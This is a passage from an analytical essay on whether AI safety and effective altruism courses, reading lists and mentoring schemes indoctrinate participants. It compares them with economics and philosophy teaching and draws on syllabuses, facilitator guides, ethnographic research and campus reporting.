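Economists also study how their teaching affects students. In this research, they use "indoctrination" more loosely than philosophers do, to mean any effect of the teaching, even if the teacher was perfectly fair. They contrast it with selection, in which the people who choose economics were already different.

At the University of Zurich, students decide each semester whether to give a small sum to two social funds. Frey and Meier (2003) found that business students gave less than others, and attributed the difference to selection. Economics students became somewhat less willing to give as their studies went on, but the decline was larger among medical and veterinary students. Few people think medical and veterinary courses teach selfishness, so a change during a course doesn't necessarily come from what the course teaches.

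Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, found a more complicated pattern in donation records at the University of Washington. Economics majors gave less than other students, but studying economics didn't reduce their giving further. Students from other subjects did give less after taking economics. Perhaps the majors already thought like economists, so the classes changed them less. If AI risk groups are similar, a course might affect curious visitors like Ruth the most and the most committed members the least. Giving less isn't always selfish, though, because the money went to two campaigning groups, and a student could learn enough economics to disagree with their campaigns.

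More recent studies disagree about whether studying economics makes people selfish. For *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* (2024), Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues surveyed 207 students at the University of Massachusetts Amherst at the start and end of a semester, mostly measuring generosity through games played for real money. Students on four intermediate economics courses began slightly less generous than students on a nutrition course and much more favourable to markets, but the two groups then changed by similar amounts. The possible exception was immigration, where the economics students became less opposed to a very restrictive policy. The researchers found little effect on selfishness in any of the four economics courses, although the courses differed in content.

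By contrast, Ifcher and Zarghamee found in *The rapid evolution of homo economicus* that even brief exposure to textbook assumptions made people act more selfishly in a laboratory. The draft by Ash and colleagues also describes a study in which law students were randomly assigned to professors. Students whose professor had an economics doctorate behaved less generously in experiments one and three years later.

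In *Do Fields of Study Shape Social Preferences?*, Petersen, Sonnabend and Weibler (2025) found signs of both selection and teaching. They used 2010 data on 218 students in Berlin who divided money between themselves and strangers. New business students were about twice as likely as new social work students to keep everything, and final-term business students about three times as likely. The new and final-term students were different people, so the change may partly reflect more generous business students dropping out. The researchers doubt this, because the two groups of business students had similar broader values.

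Likewise, if a survey finds that 80% of a group of AI safety researchers are worried about AI risk, you can't tell from that figure alone whether a programme persuaded them or they joined because they were already worried. Surveying participants on the first evening and again on the last would help, especially if the organisers also surveyed applicants they had turned away by lottery.

### When it is reasonable to trust a discipline

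Physics students can't check most of what they learn, so whether they should trust their teachers depends partly on what happens outside the classroom. Their trust is reasonable if something would probably have stopped the teachers from teaching a theory if it were false. The likelihood ratios in Ruth's case are based on the same idea.

A test by people with no stake in a false theory can stop it. Satellite navigation relies on corrections from Einstein's theory of relativity. Without them, the errors would grow by kilometres a day, and drivers would notice whether or not they believed the theory.

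British universities have examiners from other institutions review their marking. This helps maintain standards, and it also protects students by making it harder for a lecturer to reward agreement instead of good work. The protection is weaker if the examiner and the lecturer learned the subject from the same small circle of people.

Rival departments give students a chance to hear different views. G. A. Cohen could at least find out that Harvard philosophers rejected the distinction he had learned at Oxford. Agreement between rival departments is good evidence for a conclusion if they reached it independently, but much weaker evidence if they all hire from the same few universities.

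A discipline should also reward people who overturn its accepted results. In 1998, two teams of astronomers trying to measure how quickly the universe's expansion was slowing down reported that it was speeding up, and some of them later won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. Most scientists never try to overturn an accepted result, as Kuhn would have expected, but a student can trust a consensus more when she knows that anyone who refuted it would be rewarded.

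Students should be able to doubt what they are taught, or leave, without losing much. A chemistry student who comes to doubt a theory can write the expected answer in the exam and keep her friends, degree and prospects. Where doubters could lose all of these, some will keep quiet and others will leave, so a newcomer will see more agreement than there is.

Philosophy meets these conditions only in part. Philosophers can't settle by measurement whether eating meat is wrong. Schwitzgebel and colleagues note that most philosophers who write about factory farming think it would be better for typical North Americans to eat less factory-farmed meat, but some of them may have chosen the topic because they already thought so. But philosophers disagree openly across departments, and a good objection to a famous argument is one of the surest ways to get published. Leaving is easy for an undergraduate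 and much harder for a doctoral student who has spent five years among like-minded colleagues, which is partly why DiPaolo and Simpson's graduate student is a mixed case.

Economists can test more of their claims against data, but their discipline may have weaker rivals. Javdani and Chang (2025), in *Manufacturing ‘Economics’ Minds*, describe a steep hierarchy in which a few journals determine what counts as good work and students gain more from technical skill than from unorthodox ideas. They showed statements to 2,735 economics students in ten countries and randomly varied the named author. Agreement averaged 3.55 on a five-point scale when the author was mainstream, about 0.19 points lower when the author was less mainstream, and 0.40 points lower when no author was named. Yet 67% of the students said they judge arguments purely on their content.

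One statement was the economist Dani Rodrik's claim that the profession pushes economists to think alike. Three quarters of the students agreed, but they agreed less when the researchers attributed the claim to a prominent critic of mainstream economics.

Javdani and Chang attribute economics students' bias against less mainstream authors to ideology and deference to authority. The evidence for deference is stronger, because students gave anonymous statements even less credit than those with an unorthodox author's name. Some deference is sensible on questions that students can't check. The bias was more than twice as strong among doctoral students as among other students. Years of training may have increased it, or sceptics of mainstream economics may rarely apply for doctorates.

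Few people would call philosophy and economics departments cults, but their students have less reason than physics students to take their subject's conclusions on trust, and should rely more on arguments they can check themselves. An AI risk programme that met only some of the conditions would resemble these respectable disciplines, but its defenders would have to stop comparing it with physics.

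### Points of comparison

These conditions concern a whole field, but a programme can also teach well or badly within its field. Burtt (2007), in *Intention Is Not Enough*, points out that teaching is a long relationship, and proposes to ask whether a teacher tends to give students a lasting habit of holding beliefs without regard to evidence. A comparison between a programme and a discipline should therefore cover both the field and the teaching:

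- Independent tests: which of the programme's claims can outsiders check, and what did they find when they tried?
- Outside examiners: does anyone who doesn't share the organisers' views review the syllabus, the participants' work or the choice of applicants?
- Rivals: can participants easily find competent people who teach the subject differently, and do the organisers tell them where to look?
- Rewards for overturning results: has anyone gained funding, a job or respect in the field by showing that a widely held view was wrong?
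- Exit: does someone who leaves or changes her mind lose an hour's discussion a week, or her friends and her salary?
- Readings and teachers: do the readings include the ablest opponents, and do participants know what the facilitator thinks?
- Starting assumptions: which standards of reasoning do newcomers have to accept at first, and does the group question them later?
- Selection: what did participants believe before the first session, and did anyone ask them?

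## What the courses, reading lists and mentoring schemes show on paper

Organisers publish syllabuses, application forms and instructions for facilitators. In these documents, readers can find answers to some of the questions they would ask about any discipline, such as who chooses the readings and who pays for the teaching. The documents also show what organisers assigned, what they left optional and what they count as success. A course that looks fair on paper may still have been unfair in practice, because a syllabus doesn't show which comments facilitators approved of.

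### From a first course to a mentor

The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports effective altruist groups around the world, runs a free online course called *Intro to effective altruism*. It takes about 28 hours over eight weeks, with two hours of preparation and a 90-minute discussion each week. Groups have four to eight participants and one facilitator. The *EA Virtual Program Application* takes about five minutes to fill in, and applicants need only be over 18, speak enough English and show a genuine interest in the subject. In the Centre's *What’s the point of the Introduction to Effective Altruism Program?*, organisers tell facilitators that they don't expect participants to know by the end which problem they would put first.

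Most people who study with BlueDot Impact, a London non-profit, start with *AGI Strategy*, a free course on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The course takes 25 hours over five days or five weeks, in groups of about eight. BlueDot has trained 12,000 people across all its courses. It calls this one a launchpad for a career in AI safety, and describes the intended participant as someone who already thinks that the people building AGI have no serious plan for making it go well. Much of the worry among graduates could therefore come from who enrols rather than from what the course teaches.

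BlueDot Impact promises that an AI safety expert will lead each discussion. According to its *Why facilitate?*, the training it offered facilitators in 2025 took about eight hours over two weeks and covered how to run a discussion rather than AI safety. Participants therefore depend on the expertise the facilitator already had. *Facilitating Virtual Programs* says the Centre for Effective Altruism wants facilitators who understand the course content well.

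After a course like these, some people apply for a research fellowship. MATS, one of the best known, pairs newcomers to AI safety research with established researchers for ten to twelve weeks, and the mentors largely choose whom they take. In 2024 MATS published a list of core readings on strategy. It expected the average scholar to have finished a BlueDot course on alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, so for some people these programmes form a single path. MATS wasn't confident that its list was the best possible one, and thought scholars would improve mainly through practice, ideally with feedback from a mentor or peers. That feedback affects a scholar's views more than any reading list does, but very little of it is documented.

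Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran a reading group for fellows on a similar scheme. Redwood's *AI Futurism Reading List* calls its selection opinionated, says it favours ideas the staff regularly use, and suggests that readers consider whether they agree with those ideas.

### Where the critics appear

The student group EA NUS, at the National University of Singapore, uses a syllabus that staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism first drafted. The syllabus was still online in December 2025. The first seven of its eight sessions contain about 60 required items. Two of these argue against something the course promotes, though neither is mainly about AI. The fifth session includes the essay *Why I am probably not a longtermist* (longtermism is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority), and the seventh includes *Notes on Effective Altruism* by the physicist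 Michael Nielsen.

The sixth session covers AI and has ten required items. Three are listed under the case for worrying, three are about research, policy and careers, three explain evidence and Bayes' rule, and one is about futures with vast amounts of suffering. None of them argues that the danger is small. Ruth could do all the required reading on this course without reading a case against AI risk.

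The critics are in the optional list, where five of 23 items come under "Criticisms of worries about AI risk". All five are on the Effective Altruism Forum or LessWrong, and reading them would take about an hour. The writers include Ben Garfinkel, who works on AI governance, and Buck Shlegeris, who now runs Redwood Research. One item, a two-minute summary, concerns an argument by a prominent outsider, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni.

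The Centre has since improved the optional list in its own handbook. By August 2026, *More to explore on ‘Risks from Artificial Intelligence’* included Katja Grace's 41-minute *Counterarguments to the basic AI risk case* and a 17-minute essay by Nuño Sempere on his scepticism about existential risk from AI. These are much more substantial, but both writers are well known on the same two forums.

Courses often leave a lot of reading optional. Stanford's *Econ295 CS323 Spring 2025 Syllabus* (2025) sets two to four required readings a week and four to eight optional ones. It's also sensible to explain an argument before criticising it. EA NUS recommends a critical review of *The Precipice* in its fourth session, but suggests that readers save the part about AI until they have studied the argument for AI risk. Neither practice explains why the ten required items include a review of careers in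 AI safety research but nothing by a critic.

BlueDot did somewhat better in the version of its course it used earlier in 2026. In BlueDot Impact's *Unit 2*, the required readings on whether AI progress will accelerate are all about disagreement. One is a joint statement from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI develops extremely fast, and *AI as Normal Technology*, which predicts that AI will change society slowly. The optional readings include three sceptical pieces, by the forecaster Ege Erdil, the AI researcher François Chollet and the software developer Steve Newman.

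| Part of the course | Required readings | Required readings against the main conclusion | Optional critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| EA NUS, session on AI | 10 | None | 5 |
| BlueDot Impact, lesson on whether progress will accelerate | 3 | None outright, but all 3 concern disagreement | 3 |
| BlueDot Impact, lesson on an intelligence explosion | 3 | None, judging by titles | 1 that discusses a sceptical view |
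| BlueDot Impact, lesson mapping the threats | 5 | None, judging by titles | None, judging by titles |

BlueDot's sceptics mostly dispute how soon powerful AI will arrive and how quickly it will improve. Someone could accept everything they say and still think AI will eventually be very dangerous. The same is true of the dissent in 80,000 Hours' *11 essential readings on AI safety, risk, and alignment* (2025), which also recommends Erdil's case for expecting several more decades before transformative AI. A newcomer who read these lists alone could easily conclude that informed people disagree only about when the danger will come.

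Critiques also go out of date. Newman's piece, about why capable AI agents had failed to appear by the time of GPT-5, is now outdated. If organisers leave an old critique on the list while adding new arguments for the other side every few months, they will unintentionally make the critics look weaker than they are. EA NUS has the opposite problem, since its main reading on the danger of AI is a Vox article from 2018.

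By September 2026, BlueDot Impact had rearranged the course and added a lesson called "Examining the objections". The lesson comes near the end of the fourth of five units, after units on the race to build AGI, the causes of AI progress and the ways AI could do harm. Participants then write their own assessment of the situation, and the final unit is called "Start Contributing". Hearing the objections before writing the assessment is much better than hearing them afterwards. But by then participants have spent three weeks of a five-week course learning why they should worry, and the following week they begin a unit meant for people who want to help.

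### The famous texts

EA NUS requires newcomers to read four of Yudkowsky's posts from the Sequences, but these posts are about reasoning, not the dangers of AI. One of them, *The Bottom Line*, argues that if you choose a conclusion first and then collect arguments for it, those arguments can't make it any more likely to be true. By that standard, participants should be suspicious of a reading list with ten required items, none of them by a critic.

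These posts bear on DiPaolo and Simpson's question about how a group gets its members to adopt new standards of reasoning. On this syllabus, some of the standards come from one of the best-known advocates of the conclusion. That is a less serious problem because the posts don't discuss AI and Ruth can apply the standards to other subjects. She can try them on a disputed result in chemistry and see whether they help.

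The required list includes a talk by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on how one overlooked consideration can reverse the value of a whole project. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought AI risk to a wide audience, isn't listed in the AI session, even as optional reading. Ord is more prominent. Participants read one chapter of *The Precipice* and part of another, stopping just before the pages on AI, which are optional reading two sessions later. The Centre also runs an eight-week group on the whole book (Centre for Effective Altruism's *The Precipice Reading Group*).

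*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is newer than the MATS and 80,000 Hours lists, and EA NUS's readings date mostly from 2022 or before. BlueDot Impact's 2026 course covers threats in *Unit 3*, which instead assigns shorter pieces, including an essay by Holden Karnofsky on how AI systems could defeat humanity and an article about AI-enabled coups. So the typical newcomer reads a lot of Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and perhaps nothing by Yudkowsky about AI.

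### Deterrence

The written instructions mostly encourage disagreement. Facilitators on the Centre's course learn that their job is to get participants talking to each other, not to teach the content. *Running Program Sessions*, an older guide for a very similar course, gives more detailed advice. When people disagree, they should "try to figure out what the other person thinks, and why" rather than try to convince everyone. When they all agree, the facilitator can ask "what are some reasons we might be wrong?" In a 2025 programme, each group spent part of its first session working out how to disagree productively (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Week 1*, 2025).

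The seventh session of the introductory course is about doubts. In the handbook chapter *7. What do you think?*, the Centre urges readers to think for themselves and look up the strongest counterarguments. EA NUS gives participants a 90-minute exercise in which they write down the best case against an idea they have come to accept, then the best case for one they reject. The exercise suggests that the course isn't meant to discourage doubt.

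Parts of the older guide are less open. One discussion compares participants to James Orbinski, a doctor who had to choose which patients to treat when there were far too many casualties. Most questions in the guide come without answers, but here it gives the facilitator several, including "Yes!" to whether we should set priorities as Orbinski did. In the session on longtermism, facilitators ask the group for the best arguments against it. They can prepare by reading *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill's defence of the view, where the guide says the best objections "are made and addressed". A facilitator who relies on that paper will learn every objection together with its rebuttal, much like the invented facilitator with ten prepared replies.

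On BlueDot Impact's blog, a biosecurity facilitator advises colleagues to prepare a "correct" answer to each exercise (the quotation marks are the facilitator's) so they can challenge what participants say. The facilitator also signals people to finish speaking after a minute or two. This limit applies to everyone, but it is harder on dissenters because explaining what is wrong with a long argument takes longer than agreeing with it.

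Norms about sharing dangerous information could also deter questions. EA NUS lists an optional article on information hazards in biotechnology, such as published methods that might help someone make a pathogen. In AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute decided in 2018 to keep most of its new research private by default. If a facilitator told Ruth that secret results made the danger clear, she couldn't check, and asking for details could seem irresponsible. But anyone can read these courses' material, and the facilitators' instructions don't discourage objections on safety grounds.

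Some effective altruists have paid for criticism. In 2022, a contest on the Effective Altruism Forum offered $100,000 in prizes for it. The following year, Open Philanthropy gave $225,000 to essays that might change its views about AI. One of the two first prizes went to a paper arguing that financial markets don't behave as if transformative AI were near, and a second prize went to an essay arguing that AI systems are very unlikely to become deceptive by default. A community that punished every doubt wouldn't offer these prizes. Still, the funder chose the judges, and one prize is small compared with a salary, so a researcher deciding whether to spend ten years as a sceptic would want to know who hires sceptics.

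### Allegiance-building

*Running Program Sessions* treats friendship as one of a facilitator's most important priorities. It recommends spending 20 to 40 minutes of the first week's 90-minute meeting on icebreakers and chat. This makes people more comfortable speaking, which should help a shy dissenter. The guide's other reason is that people are more likely to stay after the programme if they know and like others in the community.

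Choirs and chess clubs do the same, and the guide contains no instruction to treat the belief itself as a matter of loyalty. EA NUS tells participants that effective altruists disagree about which problems matter most, and its optional readings include one essay arguing that effective altruism is a question and another arguing that it is an ideology. But friendship can produce loyalty without any instruction. If Ruth's closest friends all come from the course, she may feel disloyal when she doubts the belief, even if they would take her doubts politely.

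BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* appeals to a shared project by inviting people to join a group who are "serious about making AI go well". A participant who decided the danger from AI was small might reasonably wonder whether the others would still think her serious.

### Credibility-prejudicing

The required readings on the EA NUS syllabus that argue for worrying about AI are by Karnofsky, Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper. Cotra also worked at Open Philanthropy when she wrote her piece, and Piper is an effective altruist who was then a journalist at Vox. Newcomers could conclude that only people in the movement understand the subject. The Centre's handbook has since become less insular. Its chapter *6. Risks from artificial intelligence (AI)* also assigns *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, which Hinton and Bengio co-wrote with others.

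BlueDot also relies on outsiders for authority. Its page for the AGI course quotes the heads of Anthropic and Google, the president of the European Commission, and David Sacks, who called AGI "a potential successor species" but later complained about a "Doomer Industrial Complex". All four quotations present powerful AI as imminent, momentous or worrying. Such a selection is normal in an advertisement, but it isn't a fair sample of what leaders think.

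None of these documents belittles critics. EA NUS opens its session on doubts with a quotation from two writers who associate effective altruism with zealotry, and its optional list includes formidable opponents such as the economists Daron Acemoglu and Angus Deaton and the philosopher Amia Srinivasan. But most of them wrote around 2015 and mainly about charity, so they don't make up for the lack of outsiders writing about AI.

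In a 2020 essay on the effective altruists' forum, Zoe Cremer, a researcher with experience of the movement, objected to its use of "value-alignment" as a criterion for hiring people, funding them and taking them seriously. She argued that being value-aligned meant, in practice, agreeing with the movement's values, methods and priorities, and that a community that kept selecting for this would become too uniform to notice its own mistakes. EA NUS lists *Democratizing Risk*, a later critique she wrote with Luke Kemp, as an optional reading.

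A charity can reasonably prefer staff who share its aims, as when a malaria charity asks whether an applicant cares about malaria. This preference becomes credibility-prejudicing when selectors treat agreement as a sign of good judgement about the facts. Someone can care deeply about preventing human extinction and still think AI is unlikely to cause it. If a fellowship's selectors reject her for not being value-aligned, they have confused her values with her estimate of the risk, and next year's fellows won't hear that estimate from a colleague. There is little room for this mistake in the introductory course, which asks only for a genuine interest, but much more when a mentor picks scholars personally.

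### Affective-conditioning

Some of the material presents the subject in emotional terms. EA NUS begins its session on existential risk with a passage from Ord about failing our ancestors and betraying their trust. *Running Program Sessions* suggests that facilitators remark on how intense it is to think that everyone we know could die, then ask how people feel. The guide also has them acknowledge beforehand that the subject can be upsetting.

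Ord's passage presents neglecting the danger as shameful, but nothing in the syllabus shames participants for doubting that the danger is real. Organisers evidently expected participants to feel judged about animal welfare, and facilitators are supposed to say on that topic that the course isn't meant to convince anyone of specific moral convictions. The guide has no such reminder for the session on existential risk.

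Pride perhaps matters more than fear here. BlueDot Impact's *About this blog* gives the organisation's mission as building "the workforce that protects humanity". Someone who joins that workforce gets to see her job as heroic, and she would have to give up that view if she changed her mind about AI risk.

EA NUS says that people who change their minds in a discussion deserve celebration. This applies whichever way they move. But if a course has a required case for worrying about AI and no required case against, most people who change their minds will presumably become more worried. A facilitator could apply the rule sincerely and still celebrate almost only those people.

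### Repetition

The introductory course repeats little about AI, which is the subject of one of its eight sessions, though the two sessions before it prepare students by covering existential risk and longtermism. BlueDot's whole course is about AI, but each unit takes up a different question.

Someone who takes several programmes in a row would find some of the same authors and texts on more than one reading list. Karnofsky appears on the EA NUS, BlueDot and MATS lists. EA NUS and BlueDot both recommend Tim Urban's popular introduction to superintelligence and *What failure looks like*, an essay on how AI could gradually escape human control. BlueDot Impact's *Unit 4* assigns part of *Situational Awareness*, which is also on the 80,000 Hours list.

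Repeating the same material needn't be sinister, since a physics student meets Newton's laws again every year. But Ruth might mistakenly count three programmes as three independent opinions. Suppose she starts with 10% confidence that the risk is substantial, and thinks a well-informed group is twice as likely to be worried if the risk is substantial as if it isn't. Learning that three independent groups are worried would raise her confidence to about 47%. If all three got their view from the same few writers, they should count as roughly one group, and her confidence should rise only to about 18%.

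### Money, examiners and what counts as success

Nobody outside the movement seems to examine these courses in the way that external examiners check marking at British universities. EA NUS's syllabus credits feedback from community members, subject experts and facilitators. When the Centre for Effective Altruism revised its handbook in 2023, *Request for public input* (MvK, McCurdy and McGurk, 2023) asked the effective altruism community what should change. The Centre does tell readers that other people would have drawn up a different curriculum. It could ask a few of them what they would teach, perhaps including a machine-learning researcher who thinks AI risk is exaggerated.

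Donors pay for both courses. The Centre says they do so because many participants go on to have a greater impact than they otherwise would. BlueDot has raised $71 million. The economics course for American judges was also cheap to attend because its funders liked what it taught. A university has interests too, but a chemistry department normally gets its fees whether or not its students become chemists.

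BlueDot is more open about recruitment than many university departments are about wanting good students to stay for a doctorate. It says that it runs "a talent pipeline, not just a course", looks for promising participants while they are studying, introduces them to hiring managers and gives some of them grants. According to BlueDot Impact's *Policies*, employers and community organisers have asked who was taking its courses, and BlueDot needs a participant's permission before sharing details.

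The introductory course is less explicit about AI. The five questions the Centre uses to advertise it mention pandemics, climate change and careers but not AI, although the handbook the course is based on has a chapter on AI. Critics who speak of a "bait-and-switch" could fairly point to this omission. Applicants can find the handbook in a few seconds, so the chapter isn't hidden, but the Centre could easily add a sixth question about AI.

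BlueDot Impact's measure of success may matter more than its advertising. The organisation has reported that 25% of its graduates "land impactful roles" within six months. A participant who examines the objections, concludes that the risk is small and goes back to accountancy would count the same in this figure as someone who stopped doing the reading, even though she may have reasoned better than anyone else in her group. Organisers could raise the figure by teaching better, by admitting people who were already about to change jobs, or by spending less time on objections, and the figure alone can't show which they did.

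Law schools also publish employment rates, but a law school gets the same credit whether its graduates become prosecutors or defense lawyers. BlueDot could come closer to that neutrality if it also reported how many graduates had lowered their estimate of AI risk, and counted a well-argued change in either direction as a success.

A participant who drops out of either free course loses little beyond a certificate and some enjoyable evenings. People have more to lose at each later stage. A research fellow depends on a mentor for advice, introductions and probably a reference. If she decided halfway through that AI posed little risk, she might have to find another field, though many of the skills she had learned would be useful in ordinary machine-learning jobs.

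### AI safety at universities

Students can now also study AI safety at ordinary universities. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, taught a for-credit course on it in autumn 2025. *Self study*, a directory of AI safety courses, lists his teaching alongside BlueDot's.

A course run at a university isn't necessarily independent. MIT AI Alignment, a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, runs an eight-week reading group with the same name as the series BlueDot grew out of (*AI Safety Fundamentals*, 2026). Richard Ngo designed an early version of the series' curriculum while working at OpenAI. The series' organisers were most interested in applicants who could go on to do alignment research, according to *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*.

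Courses for credit differ more clearly in how they treat students. Stanford's requires attendance at 12 sessions, and students submit written work, discuss some of it in class and present a project at the end. A lecturer who grades students has more power over them than a volunteer facilitator does, so a dissenting student has more to fear. But the written work requires her to make her argument in full, which is hard to do in the minute or two that a BlueDot facilitator may allow.

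The MIT group's readings look different from those of the introductory effective altruism course. They cover reward misspecification (badly specified rewards), evidence that current systems are misaligned, and forecasts of AGI. MIT's *Week 1* has participants learn the main arguments for both acceleration and slowdown. Students can check more of what they read for themselves when the topics are technical. Ruth, for example, could rerun a small experiment on reward misspecification on her laptop and see whether she gets the same result.

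## What researchers, reporters and former participants have observed

Organisers can tell facilitators to welcome objections, but only people who were present know whether the facilitators did. Academics, student journalists and former participants have described how these communities work in practice.

The main academic study is *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, the 2024 ethnography by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of deciding what counts as knowledge. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed presented the research, lists the four settings that she and her colleagues examined. Each of them can pass beliefs on as well as produce them:

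- Online community-building covers forums and career advice. A student who asks which career would do the most good may get a view about AI along with the answer.
- Forecasting gives newcomers numbers, such as the chance of a catastrophe. They can repeat a number without understanding how anyone arrived at it.
- Research papers turn the worry into technical problems. Someone who works on one of these every day has less occasion to ask whether the worry was right.
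- Prize competitions pay people to answer questions that funders have chosen, and can attract outsiders who would never have joined a club.

Ahmed and colleagues conclude that recruiting people and producing research reinforce each other. They add that the community's ideas will stay influential because its members now work throughout the technology industry, universities and policy organisations.

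Much of this would also be true of economics, which recruits students, gives them problems to work on and sends them into government. The study explains how a community keeps itself going, but it doesn't follow students through a course to find out what changed their minds.

In a podcast interview with Hendrix (2024), *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Ahmed said she had met people wearing effective altruism clothing who told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community. This suggests that belonging can come before belief, which is how allegiance-building would start. It also suggests that people could belong without believing everything, and could say so to a stranger.

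Ahmed also described forum posts in which people advised each other not to mention a project's connection to effective altruism. This concealment could lead someone like Ruth to count a worried professor and a worried reading group as two separate opinions when the same donor paid for both. Ahmed said that in 2022 some computer science professors took money from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and thought of it as just another grant.

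Ahmed and colleagues published their paper in a special issue that was highly critical of the AI industry and whose contributors peer-reviewed one another's work. A reviewer from the AI safety community might have asked which findings would not apply to other young fields.

### Who works with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how insular AI safety researchers are compared with researchers in AI ethics, which concentrates on present harms such as biased software. They used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at 12 conferences since 2020, then mapped which researchers had written papers together.

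Among people with at least two such papers, 83.1% of collaborations were between members of the same camp. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall share is higher than either because a collaboration between the camps is counted in both camps' figures but only once in the total. For example, 28 collaborations within safety, 21 within ethics and 10 between the two would give nearly the same percentages.

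These percentages are consistent only if they exclude the 51% of authors in the network whose papers used the vocabulary of both camps. The camps are therefore less separate than the headline figure suggests, but the links between them are fragile, since 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections.

Organic chemists also write papers mostly with other organic chemists, so this pattern alone doesn't show indoctrination. Many of the safety papers may also come from people with no connection to effective altruism, because the category includes technical work on making systems robust. Still, a mentor in AI safety probably hasn't written anything with a researcher in AI ethics, so a student who wants to meet the critics may have to find them herself.

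Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the personal side of this separation. Transformer is a publication about AI whose main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), so the criticism comes from a publication with ties to the community. Researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area often have friends, colleagues and partners who all work in the field. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, said it was much easier to take on someone he already knew than "a random person from the internet".

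Altair's preference is understandable, and he doesn't claim that strangers reason badly. But if enough people hire this way, the effect is similar to credibility-prejudicing, because acquaintances are listened to when equally able outsiders aren't. David Krueger, an AI professor, once listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual machine-learning venues, including that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to.

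Defenders reply that the field moves too fast for conventional publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the quickest conferences take about three months. That delay is a good reason to publish early on a forum, but it doesn't explain the lack of checking afterwards. In a small pilot for *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, none of ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations seriously. One person coded all ten papers, so the true rate could be well above zero, but independent checking is not routine.

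Close-knit groups can understate danger as well as exaggerate it. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. A young researcher who moves from a reading group to an AI company may therefore face new pressure to understate the danger.

There are also signs that the community responds to events and criticism. *From paperclips to bombs*, an analysis of its online discussions, found that they turned towards more tangible risks after the release of ChatGPT. It also found that most writers discussed the whole range of risks rather than splitting into rival camps. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) says that the field has broadened in response to critics who complained of ideological homogeneity, and now includes more work on governance and on the wider systems in which people use AI. These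 changes in what people worry about don't necessarily mean that they have become more willing to worry less.

### Reporters on campus

In *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?*, a 2023 Harvard Crimson article, Scott and Wall-Feng describe a session of Harvard's introductory student fellowship. Two student leaders went through terms from the reading and asked participants which of four recommended charities they would support. One participant chose the charity ranked last. Another wondered whether vegetables might be better than the vitamin supplements that one of the charities distributes. The leaders took questions and didn't push the group towards an answer. The reporters thought the session felt more like a university class than anything else.

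The organisers had suggested which week the reporters should attend, and the topic was global health. Few people would mind a journalist watching students compare malaria charities. The session is good evidence that the group could hold an open discussion, but it doesn't show how the same leaders handled doubts about AI three or four weeks later.

The course covered several causes, but Zazie Huml, who became the group's lead on global health, found that the group itself "was only focused on longtermism and AI", and at first concluded that it was the wrong community. Another member encouraged Huml to look again, and the group then supported several global health projects. Other students with similar priorities presumably left, which would have made the remaining members look more united about AI than the people who took the course.

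Harvard's organisers also put a lot of effort into retreats. Trevor Levin, a co-president of the university-wide group, recommended plenty of one-to-one conversations, a "structured vulnerable/emotional thing", and a mix of newcomers and committed, fairly charismatic members. He thought retreats could get people to accept effective altruist principles up to 100 times faster.

This is the clearest description of possible affective conditioning in the campus reporting, and it comes from an organiser. The arguments are the same at a retreat in the woods as in a seminar room, so if people accept them far faster at the retreat, something besides the arguments must be helping. Levin denied that this was manipulation, and said that retreats gave people time to move closer to values they already wanted to live by. His defence is fairly convincing for someone who already believes she should give more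 to charity but never gets round to it. It is much less convincing for a factual belief about what AI will do, because an emotional evening can strengthen someone's resolve without her learning anything about AI.

Some Harvard participants valued the experience without accepting all of the movement's ideas. Jōsh Mysoré loves poetry and joined partly to challenge his humanist outlook. He planned to study computer science and linguistics because he thought that would do more good, but he told the reporters that there should still be poets and that his views might change back. He was considering leading a discussion group even though he disagreed with some of the movement's methods, which suggests that the group did not punish doubt.

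34th Street Magazine described a University of Pennsylvania student, Hazem Hassan, whose worry about AI is hard to attribute to a campus club. He arrived hoping to join one but found its online workspace empty, because the organisers had graduated or taken leave to work on AI safety. He read the movement's forums while reviving the club, and a forecasting study particularly worried him. He chose what to read and had no facilitator to please by agreeing, although a critic could say the forums influenced him as a reading group would have.

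The magazine's accounts of programmes for schoolchildren are more troubling. In 2022, the Atlas Fellowship chose 100 people aged 13 to 19 from more than 4,000 applicants, offered them scholarships of up to $50,000 and brought them to Berkeley. Evan Osgood, who attended before his last year of school, became convinced there that AI alignment was a serious problem. He seems glad that he went, and now does research on AI safety at Penn and is data chief for a charity that helps Ukrainian refugees.

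Samuel Ratnam attended Atlas and another programme for school pupils, Non-Trivial. He said that Non-Trivial's worksheets felt like they "indoctrinate you into an ideology", and that when he returned as a facilitator he tried to convert others to AI safety too. He still works on alignment and lives in a shared house for people in the field, so he has no obvious wish to discredit it. He may have been using "indoctrinate" loosely, to mean that the worksheets were one-sided. But a facilitator who is trying to convert people may find it hard to welcome a good objection.

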